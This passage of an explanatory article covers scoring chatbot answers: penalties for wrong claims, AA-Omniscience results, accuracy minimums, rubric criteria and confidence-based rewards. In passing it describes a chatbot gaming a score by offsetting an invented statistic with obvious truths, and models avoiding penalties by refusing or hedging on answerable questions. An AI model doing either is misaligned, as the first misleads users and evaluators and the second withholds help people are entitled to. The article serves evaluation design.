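The rule also works claim by claim, with 1 point for each right claim and a penalty for each wrong one. In the earlier example, a report with 19 right claims and one wrong one grows to 34 right and six wrong after the system adds 20 speculative claims. With a penalty of 1, the longer report wins 28 to 18. With a penalty of 3, the two tie at 16, because exactly 75% of the added claims were right. With a penalty of 9, the shorter report wins 10 to −20.

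But a chatbot could offset an invented statistic by adding three obvious truths, such as "bridges carry traffic." To prevent this, the evaluator can give points only for claims that help answer the question and limit the total points these claims can earn.

Claims that the checker can neither confirm nor refute are harder to score. Giving points for them rewards invention, while deducting points penalises sound inferences that nobody has published. Scoring them as zero avoids both problems, but lets a chatbot add them without penalty and perhaps gain points for depth. The evaluator should therefore report how many of these claims an answer contains, and could count them towards depth only if the answer presents them as uncertain.

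### A benchmark that subtracts wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. When it came out in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

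Scores have risen much higher since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which replaced the original in October 2026 and dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. But Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, having answered 68% of all questions correctly.

The published figures are enough to estimate how often the two models were wrong and how they would have scored with other penalties.

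| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Unanswered or only partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but it was wrong more than four times as often. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. The last row is hypothetical, since either model might have abstained more often if it had been told about the 3-point penalty.

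### A minimum accuracy

Deductions still let a chatbot offset an error with enough good material. That is unacceptable for some work, such as a legal memo that cites an invented case. Artificial Analysis therefore checks each piece of work in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, its version of a legal benchmark, against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric.

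Without the word "material", a strict minimum would treat all errors alike, even though a wrong page number is less serious than a wrong filing deadline. Whether an answer meets a percentage minimum also depends heavily on luck. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of its claims right, its answers have 20 claims each, and an answer needs 90% to pass. If the errors are spread at random, about a third of the answers will contain three or more errors and fail.

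A minimum for accuracy is also awkward in training. An answer with three serious errors and one with 30 both get zero, so the model gets no credit for improving from 30 to three. Once an answer passes, further accuracy doesn't raise its score unless accuracy also counts in the rest of the score.

### Scores that are never added up

Scoring accuracy and depth separately avoids having to decide how many points of depth an error is worth, a question with no agreed answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem in responsible AI, where improving safety can reduce accuracy and no framework exists for weighing one against the other.

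Separate scores can still narrow the choice. In the earlier table of five invented chatbots, Q had a higher rating and higher accuracy than R, S and T, so readers can rule those three out however they weight the two scores. They then have to choose only between P, which had the highest rating but 72% accuracy, and Q.

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, net score and hallucination rate separately, and a different model leads on each. It measures communication style in a separate benchmark, AA-PersonalityBench, which covers 30 personality traits and does not score correctness.

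Separate scores are usually best for a published comparison because they leave out the least information. Readers may go by the first column, so accuracy should come before the overall rating. But somebody eventually has to choose one chatbot, and standard training methods need a single reward. A developer who needs one number can set a minimum standard for serious errors and deduct points for the rest.

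### Writing criteria for what should be absent

Deductions and minimums need absence-based criteria, which were scarce in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. A criterion such as "The answer is accurate" adds little, because a judge can mark it as met based on a general impression. A better criterion names the evidence and describes one fault.

| Vague criterion | Criterion that a judge can check |
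|---|---|
| The answer is accurate | The claim checker found no wrong claim about why the bridge collapsed |
| The answer is well sourced | Every cited page supports the claim it is attached to |
| The answer is not overconfident | The answer presents no cause as certain that the official inquiry left open |
| The answer is concise | The answer has no more than 400 words |

The word limit is there because judges can be poor at spotting answers that are too long. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes an open-source tool for scoring with rubrics, tested an AI judge on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. The judge recognised 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. It agreed with the reference labels on factual accuracy 87% of the time. On average, its scores were too generous.

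Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request. It calculates scores much as ResearchRubrics does, with negative weights for faults. Scores can't go below zero, so once an answer reaches zero, further errors don't lower its score.

### When the judge can't tell

Autorubric also lets the judge reply "cannot assess" instead of guessing. The evaluator then decides whether to skip the criterion, give it zero or partial credit, or count it as failed.

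Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for explaining how a bridge failed, 3 for covering its inspection history and 3 for making no false claims about either. An answer meets the first two criteria, but the judge can't assess the third.

| How the evaluator treats "cannot assess" | Score |
|---|---|
| Skip the criterion | 7/7 = 100% |
| Give half credit | 8.5/10 = 85% |
| Give zero | 7/10 = 70% |

Skipping a criterion is sensible when it doesn't apply to the answer, but skipping accuracy gives a perfect score to an answer whose facts nobody has checked. Rao and Callison-Burch skipped such criteria in most of their tests. An evaluator who cares about accuracy should send unchecked answers to a person or a claim checker, and report how many remain unresolved.

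### Refining a rubric

A rubric can make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better answer in 350 difficult pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with a rubric that a model had written after seeing only the question, and 73.3% with a refined rubric.

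In their method, a model reads the question and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. It also removes duplicates and any criterion that favours a weaker model's answer over a stronger model's. On average, the rubrics grew from about seven criteria to 20. Much of the improvement came from the sample answers, since a rubric written after seeing them, but not refined, already reached 66.8%.

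The method then gives less weight to criteria whose scores rise and fall together. If depth and originality had a correlation of 0.8 and neither was correlated with accuracy, three equal weights would change to 30% each for depth and originality and 40% for accuracy. This keeps a rubric from counting the same impression twice. But if a halo effect makes the accuracy score follow the other two just as closely, accuracy gets no extra weight.

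An evaluator should exempt accuracy criteria from parts of this process. A weaker model that writes less may make fewer false claims, so the criterion "makes no unsupported claim" could favour its answer and be removed for that reason. A criterion such as "recommends no dangerous dose" is worth keeping even if all eight sample answers meet it.

### Do penalties make chatbots timid?

If the evaluator counts only errors, a chatbot might avoid penalties by refusing to answer or hedging everything. A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In an earlier edition of AA-Omniscience, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but was not among the leaders for accuracy or net score.

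The rule from Kalai and colleagues also discourages excessive caution. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that abstains when it is 90% sure gives up an expected 0.6 points. A cautious model can also guess when instructed to. On the usual version of the factual test, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini when the scoring rule was included in the question.

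Scoring can also allow for hedged claims. Suppose a plain claim earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, while a claim marked "probably" earns half a point if right and loses half a point if wrong. A model then scores best on average by stating a claim plainly when it is more than 83% sure, hedging when it is between 50% and 83% sure, and leaving the claim out when it is less than 50% sure. A model that hedged everything would earn fewer points on the claims it is sure of.

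In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a numerical confidence with each answer. The reward combined correctness with a Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%, so the model can guess with little penalty if it reports low confidence. This training improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy.

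These results come mostly from short-answer questions, and users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. An evaluator should therefore also count how often a chatbot refuses or hedges on questions it can answer correctly.

### Creative work and useful risks

None of these designs has to penalise fiction, because the checker can drop statements about invented people and places before it counts anything. Brainstorming is different because its suggestions may turn out to be right or wrong, but a wrong one does little harm if the user can test it quickly.

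The penalty for a wrong claim should equal the harm it does divided by the benefit of a right one. A claim is then worth making if its chance of being right is greater than the penalty divided by one plus the penalty. If a good idea saves an engineer 50 minutes and a bad one wastes five, the penalty is 0.1, and an idea is worth suggesting if it has more than a 9% chance of working. If a right claim in a briefing saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes 30, the penalty is 3, and a claim needs more than a 75% chance of being right.

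Users may therefore reasonably want a deeper answer with more errors, and a score with a single fixed penalty would not reflect that preference. But they can weigh the risk only if they can see the accuracy figure, which is another reason to publish it separately.
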